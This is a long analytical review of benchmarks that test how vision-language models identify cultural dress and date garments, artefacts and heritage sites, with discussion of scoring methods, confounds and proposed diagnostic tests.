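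GPT-4o's low score on matching two captions with two images is puzzling, because a model that has found the right image for one caption can simply give the other caption the remaining image. GPT-4o should therefore score about 93 percent here too. Banerjee and colleagues put chance at 25 percent, which assumes that a model may assign both captions to the same image. If a model uses each image once, chance is 50 percent, which GPT-4o barely exceeds. The cause is probably the answer format or the need to handle several images and captions in one prompt, rather than ignorance of kente. GPT-4o may also have answered a different number of questions from the other models, since its scores, unlike theirs, don't correspond to whole numbers of right answers out of 279.

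Real photographs of neighbouring cultures would probably be harder. Kente and a poncho differ in pattern and cut far more than a hanbok and a hanfu jacket do. The pictures also came from an image generator, which may draw the most stereotypical version of each garment. Banerjee and colleagues checked the images by hand, but an accurate picture can still be unusually easy to recognise. The scores combine clothing with food, architecture, religion and other subjects.

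*IndicVisionBench* (Faraz, Akash and colleagues, 2025) includes adversarial questions about Indian culture that contain a false assumption the model has to reject. For example, a question might ask why people in Kerala wear an outfit that is actually Punjabi. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.8 out of 10 on these questions and GPT-4o scored 3.0, although they got 94 and 90 percent on multiple-choice questions about the same images. Gemini models drafted the questions, which may have helped Gemini, but that can't explain GPT-4o's drop. It seems that models can often choose the right culture from a list but still go along with a user who names the wrong one.

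### Several cultures in one picture

*Culture in a Frame* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made conflation harder to avoid by mixing cultures in a single image. Its benchmark, C3B, includes 1,023 AI-generated comic pages. For each page, a model must select the cultures shown from five options, one to five of which are correct. Qwen2.5-VL, the best of 11 open models, scored 53.7 percent. That is far above chance, because five options allow 31 possible answers, but the model still missed or wrongly added a culture on almost half of the pages.

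Song and colleagues also compared the models with three graduate students on 300 pages. When a page showed one culture, the students averaged 92 percent and the models averaged 48 percent. With four or five cultures, the averages fell to 69 and 26 percent. The best open model would trail the students by less, since the models' average includes several weak ones from 2023. When judging whether a page mixed cultures, the students were always right, while the models averaged between 42 and 54 percent depending on the number of cultures, about the same as random guessing.

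C3B doesn't measure the recognition of clothing separately. A page may show a robe next to a building and a dish from the same country, and a model could identify the culture from any of them. Models identified Japan and Cambodia reliably and made many more mistakes on Finland and Somalia, so they did not recognise every European culture well.

### Tests of African, Indian and Southeast Asian culture

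Tests of a single region tend to have more detailed questions. For *Afri-MCQA* (Tonja, Anand and colleagues, 2026), native speakers of 15 African languages wrote roughly 7,500 question-and-answer pairs. In English, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78 percent when given four options and 38 percent when it had to produce the answer itself. Guessing explains only a small part of the difference, since correcting for it lowers the 78 percent to 71. The model could often recognise the right term but not supply it, even though the prompt named the country. These figures combine ten categories of image, but if dress follows the same pattern, a multiple-choice score will greatly overstate how often a model can name an African garment in a caption.

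*DRISHTIKON* (Maji, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) covers India and takes some of its wrong options from neighbouring regions or from the same state as the right answer. This tests whether a model can do more than recognise an outfit as Indian. GPT-4o-mini did best overall. Maji and colleagues give the results for attire only in a chart, but describe attire as one of the concrete subjects on which the stronger models did well, in contrast to religion or medicine. Models did better on Kerala, Gujarat and West Bengal than on Mizoram and the Lakshadweep islands. However, Maji and colleagues wrote the questions before searching for a picture to go with each, so a model may be able to answer some of them without looking at the clothes.

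*Rice-VL* (Pranav, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 11 Southeast Asian countries, with clothing as one of 14 subjects. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude 3 Opus scored 0.82 on Thailand and 0.40 on Timor-Leste, and GPT-4o scored 0.72 and 0.26. When the prompt said the setting was Southeast Asian, GPT-4o's score rose to 0.71 on Timor-Leste but fell to 0.49 on Thailand. Pranav and colleagues emphasise the improvements, and naming the region may well prevent some confusion with more distant cultures, but it doesn't help reliably. In a separate task, models had to draw a box around an object. They did relatively well on clothing, probably because garments are large and easy to see, so finding the garment is evidently not the main difficulty.

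None of these tests gives a separate score for Arab or Latin American dress, and the newest models tested date from 2025. It is therefore unknown how accurately the frontier models of late 2026 would identify a kebaya or a Yoruba wrapper, though they would presumably do better than GPT-4o.

### Why benchmarks treat countries as cultures

Awal and colleagues use the country as a stand-in for a cultural group, but people from the same country can give different correct answers to the same question. When asked for the local name of a drum in a picture, Nigerians gave answers that included *ìlù*, which is Yoruba, and *igba*, which is Igbo. Nigerians scored only 62 percent when graded against each other, compared with more than 80 percent for Iranians. GPT-4o's 43 percent on Nigeria is therefore closer to a realistic maximum than it appears, though the human figure covers only questions with at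 least three answers.

Using country as a stand-in for culture is especially unreliable for clothing, because people often use dress to show which group within a country they belong to. A question about "Ethiopian dress" has no single answer in a country with more than 80 ethnic groups. Only four people wrote and answered the Ethiopian questions in CulturalVQA. Country labels also fit emigrants and minorities poorly. A country-based test may count a Punjabi family in Canada as wearing Indian clothes in one photograph and Canadian clothes in another.

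Researchers use countries anyway mainly because they need people who know the culture, and recruitment platforms make it much easier to find "someone in Rwanda" than a member of a particular community. Awal and colleagues couldn't find enough annotators on Amazon's platform even for some whole countries, and turned to research networks instead. They also took their pictures from a collection of facts about 196 countries, so the pictures were already labelled by country.

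Using units smaller than a country solves part of the problem. Faraz and colleagues label images by Indian state and put the 320 of their 4,117 images that apply to all of India in a separate category. Tonja and colleagues recruited by language, which separates Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa speakers within Nigeria. But a state can contain many communities, and Hausa speakers live in Niger as well as Nigeria. Smaller units also need more questions. Dividing a benchmark's 94 questions on Ethiopia among the country's peoples and then by facet would leave only one or two in each group. For dress, it might be better to give up equal coverage of countries and collect a few hundred photographs for each of a few pairs of regional dress that models are likely to confuse.

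### Garments that several countries claim

People dispute where some garments come from, so even perfect labels for the wearer's community wouldn't settle every answer. Hanbok is the best-known case in East Asia. In November 2020 the Chinese company behind the dress-up game *Shining Nikki* withdrew a hanbok outfit after Chinese players objected to its being presented as Korean, and announced that it would close the game's Korean version. At the opening of the Beijing Winter Olympics in February 2022, a woman in hanbok appeared among representatives of China's 56 recognised ethnic groups. South Korean politicians accused China of claiming Korean culture as its own. The Chinese embassy in Seoul replied that such dress belongs both to the Koreans of the peninsula and to China's ethnic Koreans.

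Those who call hanbok a branch of hanfu point out that Korean courts adopted Chinese official dress, including the round-collared robe. Opponents reply that murals in Korean tombs from around the fifth century already show a jacket worn with a skirt or trousers, and that Korean fashions influenced the Chinese court under the Yuan. Both sides can be right about particular garments, since influence in one period doesn't rule out separate development in another.

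Lee and colleagues ask "Which country's traditional clothing is this person wearing?" and accept only answers such as "Korea", "Joseon" or "Korean dress". For an ethnic Korean woman photographed in north-eastern China, the question does not distinguish between the name of the garment (hanbok), the place where its form developed (Korea), the community that wears it (Koreans in several countries) and the place where she lives (China). A model that answers "China" may have confused hanbok with hanfu, or may have correctly recognised the street behind her. The scoring rule also counts any answer that contains an accepted phrase as correct, so "This is a kimono, not a Korean dress" would get full marks.

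Asking for the name of the garment avoids most of the dispute over who influenced whom. A modern women's hanbok is not what people today mean by hanfu, nor is it a kimono, so a benchmark can mark both answers wrong. An official's round-collared robe is harder to identify. Joseon Korea modelled its version on that of Ming China, and a photograph that doesn't show the hat or badge clearly may not contain enough information to tell them apart. The right answer is then "Ming or Joseon", and a test that accepts only one of them rewards lucky guesses.

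Southeast Asia has many garments that several countries share without much argument. The kebaya, a fitted blouse that opens at the front, joined UNESCO's heritage list in 2024 after a joint nomination by Brunei, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Pranav and colleagues allow for overlap of this kind by giving partial credit for a related country:

score = (text + culture + country / 2) / 3

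The text and culture marks are 0 or 1. The country mark is 2 for the right country, 1 for another Southeast Asian country, and 0 for a country outside the region or none at all. An otherwise perfect answer gets 1.00 with the right country, 0.83 with another Southeast Asian country and 0.67 with none. This penalises a model too heavily for calling an Indonesian kebaya Malaysian, since the garment belongs to both countries. The scoring is also too generous when a garment is specific to one country, because a model that names the wrong Southeast Asian country scores higher than one that names no country.

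*Crowdsource, Crawl, or Generate?* (2025) describes a collection of Southeast Asian images. Its labelling form separates things that originate in the region from things that came from elsewhere but are now common there, so annotators don't have to assign a shared garment to one nation. Banerjee and colleagues instead name the country in the caption whenever a garment isn't unique to one place. That makes the caption unambiguous, but the model may then have to rely on the background or the wearer's face to choose the image. For the kebaya, the simplest fair rule would be to accept any of the five countries and count an answer as conflation only if it names a place where the garment isn't traditional.

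## Telling one historical period from another

A model that correctly identifies an outfit as Chinese may still place it in the wrong century. Hanfu-Bench has only 138 single-picture questions about period, and there seems to be no similar test for the historical dress of any other country. The larger tests of dating use museum objects, buildings and old photographs, so most of the evidence comes from them.

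### Attribution, ordering and anachronism

Period attribution means assigning an object or style to its historical period. For instance, a model might label a long one-piece robe whose front panel wraps around the body "Qin or Han", the period Zhou and colleagues associate with that style. Chronological ordering means arranging several objects by age, such as a Tang, a Song and a Ming outfit. Cultural anachronism means interpreting an object through materials, techniques or ideas that do not belong to its period. For example, a caption might attribute the purple of a Tang scarf to synthetic dye, which did not exist before the 19th century.

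A model can succeed at one of these and fail at another. It might identify the older of two robes without being able to name either dynasty. It might correctly attribute the scarf to the Tang and still include the synthetic dye.

The term "cultural anachronism" comes from *On the Cultural Anachronism and Temporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (Ranjan, Jha and colleagues, 2026). One of the paper's examples is a sculpture from the third century BC described in the vocabulary of 19th-century European art.

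### How earlier computer vision dated clothes and portraits

Researchers were using computers to date photographs by people's appearance well before VLMs could answer questions. For *A Century of Portraits* (2015), Ginosar, Rakelly and colleagues collected 37,921 portraits from American high-school yearbooks. They cropped the women's portraits to the face and hair and trained a neural network to predict which of 83 years each came from. The network found the exact year for 11 percent of the test portraits, compared with 1.2 percent for guessing, and its median error was four years. Most of the confusion was between neighbouring years. On 56 portraits of celebrities, however, it found the exact year only once, and the median error rose to nine years. This may be because celebrities had different hairstyles from schoolgirls.

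Vittayakorn, Berg and Berg (2016), in *When Was That Made?*, did the same for whole outfits, sorting them into decades from the 1900s to the 2000s. Their best network, trained on Flickr photographs, had a mean error of 11.5 years on other Flickr pictures and 14.2 years on museum pictures. A version trained only on black-and-white images did about two years worse, so the colour of the photograph helped but can't have been the main clue. Parts of the network responded to cinched waists from the 1940s and 1950s and to leisure suits from the 1970s.

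*From Culture to Clothing* (2021) describes dating a photograph by finding similar ones with known dates. The matches fitted the period better when the search also used cultural features inferred for the photographs. *What's in a Decade?* (2022) mentions earlier networks that dated a portrait from the face, the torso or a small patch of the image. In 2025, Tekaya and colleagues tested 37 VLMs on dating pictures.

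All this clothing work relied on photographs, many of them dated, from a century in which fashions changed quickly. There are no photographs of the Ming court, so a model has to learn what Ming dress looked like from paintings, excavated textiles, museum pages and modern reproductions, often dated no more precisely than to the dynasty.

### Dating Indian artefacts

Ranjan and colleagues built TAB-VLM, the most detailed of the recent tests. They started with about 220,000 objects from Indian museums and kept 1,600, which they sorted into eight periods from prehistory to the present. They dropped objects whose dates were ambiguous or disputed, so their test, like Hanfu-Bench, leaves out some of the hardest cases. It has 600 multiple-choice questions, 100 for each of six tasks. The best of the ten models was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025:

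| Task | Chance (%) | GPT-5.2 (%) | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the materials that did not yet exist | 6.25 | 92.1 | 0.92 |
| Pick the object's period from four | 25 | 65.0 | 0.53 |
| Find the one object of four from another period | 25 | 57.1 | 0.43 |
| Pick the manufacturing techniques that existed | 6.25 | 56.0 | 0.53 |
| Find the three objects of five from the same period | 10 | 45.2 | 0.39 |
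| Put four objects in order of age | 4.2 | 37.2 | 0.34 |
| All | 12.8 | 58.7 | 0.53 |

The score on materials is high, but some of the options were plastic or acrylic for an ancient object, and a model can pick those without working out the period, perhaps without even looking at the picture. Ranjan and colleagues don't report a run without images, which would have shown how often this works. Museum visitors would be most likely to meet a cultural anachronism in a model's own description of an object, but none of the tasks has the model write one, so TAB-VLM is mostly a test of dating.

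The ordering score is low partly because the scoring is strict. With four objects there are 24 possible orders, and only one of them gets any credit. Ranjan and colleagues also rescored GPT-4o's answers with Kendall's tau, which gives credit for each pair of objects in the right order:

tau = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Four objects make six pairs, so swapping two neighbours in the correct order reverses one pair and gives a tau of (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. GPT-4o got the whole order right 30 percent of the time, but its average tau was 0.62, so 81 percent of the pairs were in the right order.

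It isn't clear that ordering is a separate weakness. If a model dates each object correctly 65 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will date all four correctly 18 percent of the time (0.65⁴). GPT-5.2 put the objects in the right order twice as often. But the objects in an ordering question came from periods at least two steps apart, so dating one of them a single period too early or too late would not reverse the order. Ordering should therefore be much easier than dating all four correctly. Asking the same model to date each object separately, without options, and then to order them would settle the question.

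When the models chose the wrong period, they chose an adjacent one 68 percent of the time. If the wrong answers were spread evenly over the eight periods, only about a quarter would be in an adjacent one. The models could evidently estimate an object's age roughly, but a plain accuracy score doesn't measure this, because it counts an answer that is one period off the same as one that is three thousand years off.

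Some of the errors arose because models tended to take weathered objects for older ones. GPT-5.2, for example, judged a well-preserved Bronze Age seal to be more recent than a worn Classical sculpture that is at least 1,600 years younger. In *Seeing Time*, Zhou, Qing and colleagues (2026) found a similar shortcut with photographs taken since 1952. They showed models two colour pictures and asked which was earlier. GPT-5.2 was right 77 percent of the time, but only 57 percent when they converted the newer picture to greyscale. InternVL3.5-8B fell from 65 to 25 percent, far below chance. Image generators also associate a period with a visual style. In *Synthetic History* (2025), they produced paintings for the 17th century, engravings for the 18th and monochrome photographs for the 1910s, even when the prompt didn't specify a style.

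I would not read much into the TAB-VLM scores for single periods, because some periods had very few objects. GPT-4o got none of the Iron Age or Early Medieval objects right, but there were only nine from the Iron Age and six from the Early Medieval period.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores for the eight periods add up to 49 right answers out of 100, but its accuracy in the main results is 58.8 percent on the same task. GPT-4o dated 67.9 percent of 84 Western artefacts correctly, compared with 60.3 percent of the Indian ones, but with so few questions, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

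### Whether models notice an anachronism

In *AnachroBench*, Park, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models can recognise anachronisms. They used an image model to insert an object from after 1930, such as a golf cart or a helicopter, into 1,600 photographs from 1870 to 1929. The vision-language models had to say whether the object was there and whether the scene was consistent with a stated country and period.

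Many models recognised an object that didn't fit the period but still accepted the picture. Of the edited pictures in which they recognised the object, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 92 percent, GPT-4o 74 percent and Llama-3.2-11B 23 percent. Three people averaged 89 percent. Signs of editing alone don't explain the better models' rejections, because GPT-4o accepted nearly all of the pictures into which Park and colleagues had inserted an object that fit the period.

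How often the models rejected a scene depended heavily on the type of object in it. On average, the 18 models recognised both traffic cones and helicopters more than 90 percent of the time, but they rejected only 20 percent of the scenes with a cone, compared with 60 percent of those with a helicopter. Perhaps they were much better at dating helicopters. In clothing, a wristwatch on a Tang lady would be comparable to the helicopter. A collar that came into use two centuries after the period shown is probably harder to notice than a traffic cone, and AnachroBench doesn't include anachronisms that subtle.

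### Whether larger models date objects better

Ranjan and colleagues conclude that cultural anachronism "represents a fundamental limitation rather than a scaling problem". Their own results don't support this. In every family for which they tested two sizes, the larger model did better overall. The table gives the three families whose sizes are public, in billions of parameters (B), with scores in percent:

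| Family and sizes | Overall | Materials | Period attribution | Ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, 2B and 7B | 19.7 → 32.8 | 15.2 → 70.7 | 47.5 → 52.7 | 1.3 → 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3B and 7B | 29.0 → 42.6 | 25.4 → 69.0 | 52.5 → 58.8 | 11.5 → 14.0 |
| InternVL3, 2B and 8B | 30.5 → 36.2 | 45.0 → 59.0 | 52.0 → 53.0 | 8.0 → 9.0 |

Their claim has some support on period attribution alone. More than half of the improvement in both Qwen families came from the question about materials, while period attribution improved by one to six points, which could be due to chance with 100 questions. But a range of 2 to 8 billion parameters is too narrow to show how much scale can help.

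Zhou, Qing and colleagues covered a much wider range, asking models to assign 887 Chinese objects, including jade, porcelain, coins and fans, to one of five dynasties. Within the Qwen3-VL family, accuracy was 26 percent at 2B parameters, 40 at 4B, 38 at 8B and 50 at 235B. Larger models seem to date objects better, but accuracy rises slowly with size. When the same models had to put objects in chronological order, they ordered 53, 58, 61 and 62 percent of pairs correctly. The 235B model scored only one point higher than the 8B model, despite being almost thirty times the size.

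Even these modest scores may overstate how well the models can tell periods apart, because the type of object is a clue to its dynasty. Most of the coins in the collection are from the Tang and Song, and nearly all the fans are from the Ming and Qing. A model that recognised only the type of object, and always answered with the most common dynasty for that type, would get 300 of the 887 right, or 34 percent, compared with GPT-5.2's 40 percent.

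### Naming a heritage site and dating it

*ChinaHeritaQA*, which Zhang, Ma and colleagues published in June 2026, contains 14,133 questions about 51 World Heritage sites in China. Its 2,279 pictures come from the social network Weibo. Each question has five options, and the questions cover seven subjects, including the site's name, its historical background and the dynasty in which it was built.

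Qwen3-VL-8B, the best of six open models, correctly named the site 95.1 percent and its dynasty 64.4 percent of the time. Dynasty was the hardest or nearly the hardest subject for every model. Wrong answers tended to be the Ming, Qing, Song or Tang, all famous dynasties.

Three co-authors, native speakers of Chinese but not heritage experts, answered 50 questions on each subject. They averaged 76 percent on the name of the site and 44.7 percent on the dynasty. All three gave the same answer to only 8 of the 50 dynasty questions. Their kappa was 0.247, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. No experts on buildings took part, so these results are not evidence that the models date buildings better than experts do.

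### Do the models know the history?

Zhang and colleagues infer that the models have enough historical knowledge but cannot link it to the image. Their main evidence is that Qwen3-VL-8B scored 78.4 percent on historical background, 14 points more than on dynasty. Their reasoning is that a model with knowledge of the background should also have knowledge of the period, so the difficulty must be in identifying the period from the image.

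I don't think this follows.

A model can score 78.4 percent on background questions without knowing any dates. One of the sample options says that a site dates from the seventh century and symbolises the status of Tibetan Buddhism. A model that recognises the Potala Palace can choose this option from the mention of Buddhism alone, whereas a dynasty question gives no such clue.

The 95 percent score on site names further weakens the inference. Once a model has recognised a famous site, it can recall the dynasty from text without judging the style of the roof. If it then gives the wrong dynasty, the most likely explanation is that it never learned the right one or failed to recall it. One could test this by asking the same model, without a picture, in which dynasty the site it has just named was built. If it answered correctly without the picture but wrongly with it, that would be good evidence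 for a failure of grounding, but Zhang and colleagues report no such test.

Another explanation is that some of the answers marked wrong are correct. The dynasty labels apply to whole sites, and many Chinese sites were built over centuries. Construction of the Great Wall began long before the Ming, but most of the wall that tourists photograph near Beijing is Ming work. If the label gives the earliest dynasty, a model that correctly dates the section in the picture is marked wrong. This would also make the answers marked wrong cluster on the Ming and Qing, because most of the visible buildings date from those dynasties.

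Mislabelled sites can't fully explain why models favour famous periods. Models also did so on the collection of Zhou, Qing and colleagues, where every object has its own label, checked by museum experts. One model misidentified a Qing blue-and-white pot as Ming, on the grounds that such porcelain reached its peak in the early Ming. Qwen2.5-VL-7B dated none of 23 Yuan test objects correctly, compared with 42 to 58 percent of the objects from each of the other four dynasties.

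Evidence from the other benchmarks is mixed. Ranjan and colleagues sorted 96 of GPT-4o's errors by hand. They attributed 12 of the 16 errors in dating to missing knowledge and only three to misreading the image, which is the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues infer. The sample is small, and it is hard to tell from a wrong answer what caused it.

Park and colleagues picked 84 difficult pairs of original and edited photographs and added a note to the question giving the name of the inserted object and the date when it appeared. With the note, GPT-4o judged 93 percent of the pairs correctly, up from 11 percent. Llama-3.2-11B stayed at 5 percent, so it apparently couldn't use the date even when it had one. GPT-4o could use the date, but the note also pointed out the object, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't show whether the earlier errors came from missing knowledge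 or from a failure to pick out the relevant evidence.

### Periods with blurred edges

Dynasties begin and end on political dates. Women's skirts did not change when the Ming fell in 1644, and a skirt from 1640 may look exactly like one from 1650. With discrete labels, a model still has to classify the first as Ming and the second as Qing.

Schneider and Bell (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Art-Historical Dating with Vision–Language Models*, handle this by treating dates as ranges. A catalogue entry of "circa 1400" becomes 1380 to 1420, while "circa 2000" becomes 1995 to 2005. From the embedding of an artwork they predict three years: a central estimate, an early bound and a late bound. They train each prediction with what statisticians call the pinball loss:

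loss = max(τ × (y − q), (τ − 1) × (y − q))

Here y is the true year (or the middle of the range), q is the predicted year and τ is the quantile, not Kendall's tau. For the late bound, τ is 0.9. If the true year is 1650, a prediction of 1640 gives a loss of 0.9 × 10 = 9, but a prediction of 1660 gives a loss of only 0.1 × 10 = 1. Training therefore pushes the late bound upwards until about nine in ten works are older than it. The early bound works the same way in the other direction, and together they should contain about 80 percent of the true dates. Schneider and Bell then widen the range if it is too narrow on works they had set aside.

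A date range such as "1580 to 1680" would suit many garments better than "Ming". A simpler improvement for multiple-choice tests would be to report how far off in time the wrong answers are, so that mistaking a Ming outfit for Song counts as a smaller error than mistaking it for Han.

Schneider and Bell also warn that a model may date a drawing correctly partly by relying on how a museum digitised it, because museums collected, preserved and photographed some periods and places more than others, and in different ways. They call this "temporal entanglement", and use the term to describe a pattern rather than a proven cause.

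### What carries over to clothing

Models' tendency to misdate pottery by one period very probably extends to clothing. Neighbouring periods share garments as well as pots, and the overlap may be greater for clothes because people kept wearing old styles. Models probably also assign clothes too readily to famous periods. A model might associate a mamian skirt with the Ming, much as it does blue-and-white porcelain, although both exist in other dynasties.

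AnachroBench gives some evidence from pictures that include clothes, because the filter for its photographs required visible clothing to match the period. Six models had to identify the country and period of the original photograph in each of the 84 difficult pairs, with three options for each question. All six did better on country, by 16 to 41 points. This fits the idea that place is easier to recognise than date. However, the wrong options for period included a neighbouring period, while the wrong countries could be as different as Korea and France. Street signs and buildings would also help with the country.

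GPT-4o scored 60 percent on Indian artefacts and 73 percent on the period of single hanfu outfits. The two tests used different answer options and chose their objects differently, so these scores don't show that clothes are easier to date.

Some clues to the age of other objects are also weaker or missing for clothing. A heritage site has a name and a fixed location, so a model that recognises it can recall its history. An ordinary jacket has no name, so a model has to date it from the cut, cloth and ornament. Wear is a poor clue to the age of a sculpture, and it doesn't help with most hanfu photographs because the clothes are new. The type of object is also less informative for clothing. Coins and fans in the *Seeing Time* collection are concentrated in certain dynasties, whereas people in every dynasty wore some kind of robe.

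Like a heritage site, an outfit can combine parts from several periods, such as a Song-style jacket over a Ming-style skirt. Labelling the whole outfit with one period is then as misleading as assigning one dynasty to a temple complex that took 600 years to build.

### Revived and modernised dress

An old pot was normally made in the period its style belongs to, but revived dress can be made a thousand years later. A photograph of a Tang-style robe sewn in 2024 for a television drama has at least three correct dates: the Tang for the style, 2024 for the robe, and the day the picture was taken. A user who asks "When is this from?" could mean any of them.

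In their fashion study, Vittayakorn and colleagues trained a network to tell when clothes were made, then ran it on pictures from fashion shows held between 2000 and 2015. Every outfit was new, so an answer such as "1960s" was wrong as a date of making, but it could still be a fair description of the style. Vittayakorn and colleagues therefore treated it as the decade that had inspired the collection, and asked people to name that decade too. On the 300 collections for which most of the people agreed, the network gave the same decade 58 percent of the time.

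The period questions in Hanfu-Bench cover only style and exclude modernised dress, such as a mamian skirt with a zip and a printed pattern, worn with a T-shirt. A good answer for such an outfit would say that the skirt is recent but has a form best known from the Ming, because "Ming" or "modern" alone would be incomplete.

Revival also makes anachronism harder to judge. A model that mentions polyester when describing a Ming skirt in a museum is wrong, but it may well be right about a modern skirt in the same style from an online shop. The reverse error is to describe the shop's skirt as something a Ming lady wore. To avoid both errors, a model has to judge whether the garment itself is old before describing its materials or wearer, and none of these benchmarks tests that. A benchmark could do so fairly easily by showing photographs of museum garments and modern copies of them, and asking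 when each garment's style was current and when the garment was made.

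## Seeing a feature, naming it and dating it

When a vision-language model assigns a Ming-style outfit to the Tang, it may have failed in one of three ways. It may have missed the relevant detail, such as the flat panel at the front of the skirt. It may have detected the panel but not linked it to the name "mamian skirt". Or it may have recognised the skirt but not linked the style to the right period. An accuracy score counts all three as the same error, although a sharper image might fix the first and would not fix the third.

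### Four tests on one skirt

Four questions would help to separate these failures:

1. The model sees photographs of two skirts and has to say whether they have the same cut. In half of the pairs, both are mamian skirts, in different colours. In the other half, one is a mamian skirt and the other is pleated all the way round, in the same colour.
2. The model sees one mamian skirt and has to name this type of skirt, without a list of options.
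3. The model sees no picture and has to say which dynasty the mamian skirt is most typical of.
4. The model sees the skirt again and has to say which dynasty "this type of skirt" is most typical of.

The two questions about the dynasty differ only in whether they identify the skirt by name or by picture. Both use the phrase "most typical" because Han women also wore the skirt under the Qing.

| Match | Name | Date from the name | Date from the picture | Most likely explanation |
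|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | The model knows the history but doesn't register the cut |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | It registers the cut and knows the history, but doesn't link the cut to the name |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | It recognises the skirt but doesn't know its period |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | It knows the period but doesn't recall it when a picture replaces the name |
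| Pass | Fail | Either | Pass | It links the look directly to the dynasty, uses other clues or guesses |

A model that passes every test except dating the picture doesn't fit the three-way split, because it has all the knowledge it needs. One possible explanation is that its language model works out what the picture shows only in its later layers, after the layers that recall facts.

Each test needs a control. MiniCPM-V 2.6 did no better than chance on most of Hanfu-Bench's four-picture questions, so a model might fail the matching test because it can't handle two pictures at once. Asking whether the two skirts are the same colour would reveal this. A model that always answers "Ming" would pass both questions about the dynasty, so the test also has to include garments typical of other dynasties.

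### Fine detail in modern clothing

Modern clothes make it easier to study whether models detect details, because recognising a V-neck takes little cultural knowledge. Shukla and Sonalkar (2025), in *Can GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Predict Fine-Grained Fashion Product Attributes?*, had two inexpensive models label 18 attributes in 1,000 photographs, including sleeve length, neckline, fabric and pattern. The prompt listed the possible answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash reached a macro F1 of 56.8 and GPT-4o-mini 43.3.

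F1 combines precision and recall. For round necklines, precision is the share of the model's "round" answers that are right, and recall is the share of round necklines that it labels "round".

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the possible answers, so a rare answer counts as much as a common one. Suppose 90 of 100 tops have a round neckline and 10 have a V-neck, and a model always answers "round". Its accuracy is 90 percent, but its F1 is 0.95 for round necklines and 0 for V-necks, so its macro F1 is only 0.47. A model that always answered "female" in Hanfu-Bench would also have a low macro F1. The overall scores above are averages over the 18 attributes.

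Both models scored above 60 on hats. On necklines, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored above 46, but GPT-4o-mini scored below 21. GPT-4o-mini's gap between hats and necklines was at least 39 points, about the same as GPT-4o's gap between gender and collar in Hanfu-Bench. The two gaps come from different models and measures, and necklines had more possible answers than hats. Still, a model can evidently have this much trouble with necklines even when the task involves no Chinese terms.

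In their follow-up, *Zero-Shot Product Attribute Labeling with Vision-Language Models*, Shukla and Sonalkar (2026) tested newer models on 5,000 photographs from the same collection. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a macro F1 of 64.0 and GPT-5 had 61.1. This time the prompt also included the wearer's gender, the type of garment and the camera angle, so better models may not explain all of the improvement. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 70 on shape, 55 on pattern and 49 on fabric. Fabric can be hard to judge from a photograph, and there is no human score for comparison.

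The models were especially bad at recognising when a question didn't apply, for instance because the photograph showed no coat. GPT-5 did best at this, with an F1 of only 37. A model with this weakness might also name a sleeve type when a hanfu photograph doesn't show the sleeve.

*The MODA General Attribute Suite* (Mitra, September 2026) reports results mostly for models trained on fashion labels. On full-body photographs from the collection that Shukla and Sonalkar used, Mitra's own model reached a macro F1 of 69, and FashionCLIP 2.0, an earlier fashion model, reached 59. Mitra could not reproduce the earlier selection of test photographs, so these scores aren't comparable with GPT-5's.

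Qwen3-VL-8B, without fashion training, scored 18 on pictures cropped to a single garment. But this score pools all the answers instead of averaging over them, and it counts an answer as wrong whenever the original labellers left that attribute blank, as they did for two thirds of the attributes. On labelled attributes alone, the model scored 29, which is still poor.

Mitra also describes a mismatch in vocabulary that looked like a failure to see. One trained model answered "square" for 1,242 of 1,856 pictures in a test that accepted only "V-neck" and "round". It scored 5 on necklines, while a model that matched pictures with text descriptions scored 81. Mitra attributes this mainly to the different sets of labels used in training and testing. That can't be the whole explanation, because the trained model could have answered "round". The same problem could affect hanfu tests, where a model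 that correctly describes a tan collar as "U-shaped" may get no credit.

### Detail or vocabulary?

Results from Hanfu-Bench suggest that part of the "cultural" gap may be a general weakness on fine detail. On single pictures, GPT-4o and Doubao did better on lower garments than on collars, by 30 and 22 points. If vocabulary were the main problem, they should have done better on collars, because most of the benchmark's collar names are ordinary words for shapes, whereas "mamian skirt" means nothing to someone who doesn't know Chinese dress. A skirt fills much more of the picture than a collar does, so for these two models the size of the feature may have mattered more than how specialised its name was.

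InternVL2.5 fits the vocabulary explanation better, because it did worse on lower garments than on collars or lapels. Single-picture scores were also lower with English prompts, which suggests that terminology was part of the problem. Both explanations are probably partly right, and how much each one explains varies by model.

A more direct test would ask about the same lapels twice, once in plain words ("Do the front edges overlap or meet in the middle?") and once with the Chinese terms. It would also ask the plain question about modern jackets. Suppose a model scored 80 percent on the jackets, 75 on hanfu in plain words and 60 on hanfu with the terms. Of the 20-point gap, 5 points would come from the unfamiliar clothes and 15 from the vocabulary. If the model also scored only 60 on the jackets, there would be no cultural gap.

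### What image embeddings hold about dates

An embedding can contain information that a model doesn't use in its answers, which is a reason to examine embeddings directly. Tekaya and colleagues did this with TIME10k, a collection of 10,091 pictures that they presented in October 2025. The pictures show six classes of object: aircraft, cars, musical instruments, mobile phones, ships, and weapons and ammunition. The researchers suggest adding clothing.

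They tested 37 models by comparing each picture with sentences such as "Was introduced in the year 1850", one for every year from 1700 to 2024. The predicted year was the one in the sentence whose embedding had the largest dot product with the picture's embedding.

With the prompt "Was built in the year", the best model, a version of EVA-CLIP, was off by 6.2 years on average. OpenAI's CLIP models were off by 7 to 11 years, and the worst model by 145. Changing the prompt raised CLIP's average error from 9 years with "Was built in the year" to 16 with "Was first introduced in the year" and 48 with the year alone. A wrong date from one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the embedding lacks the information.

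The error also varied widely between classes. These are the results for the best model:

| Class | Pictures | Years covered | Average error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 4,393 | 1888–2024 | 2.6 |
| Mobile phones | 4,337 | 1984–2024 | 2.7 |
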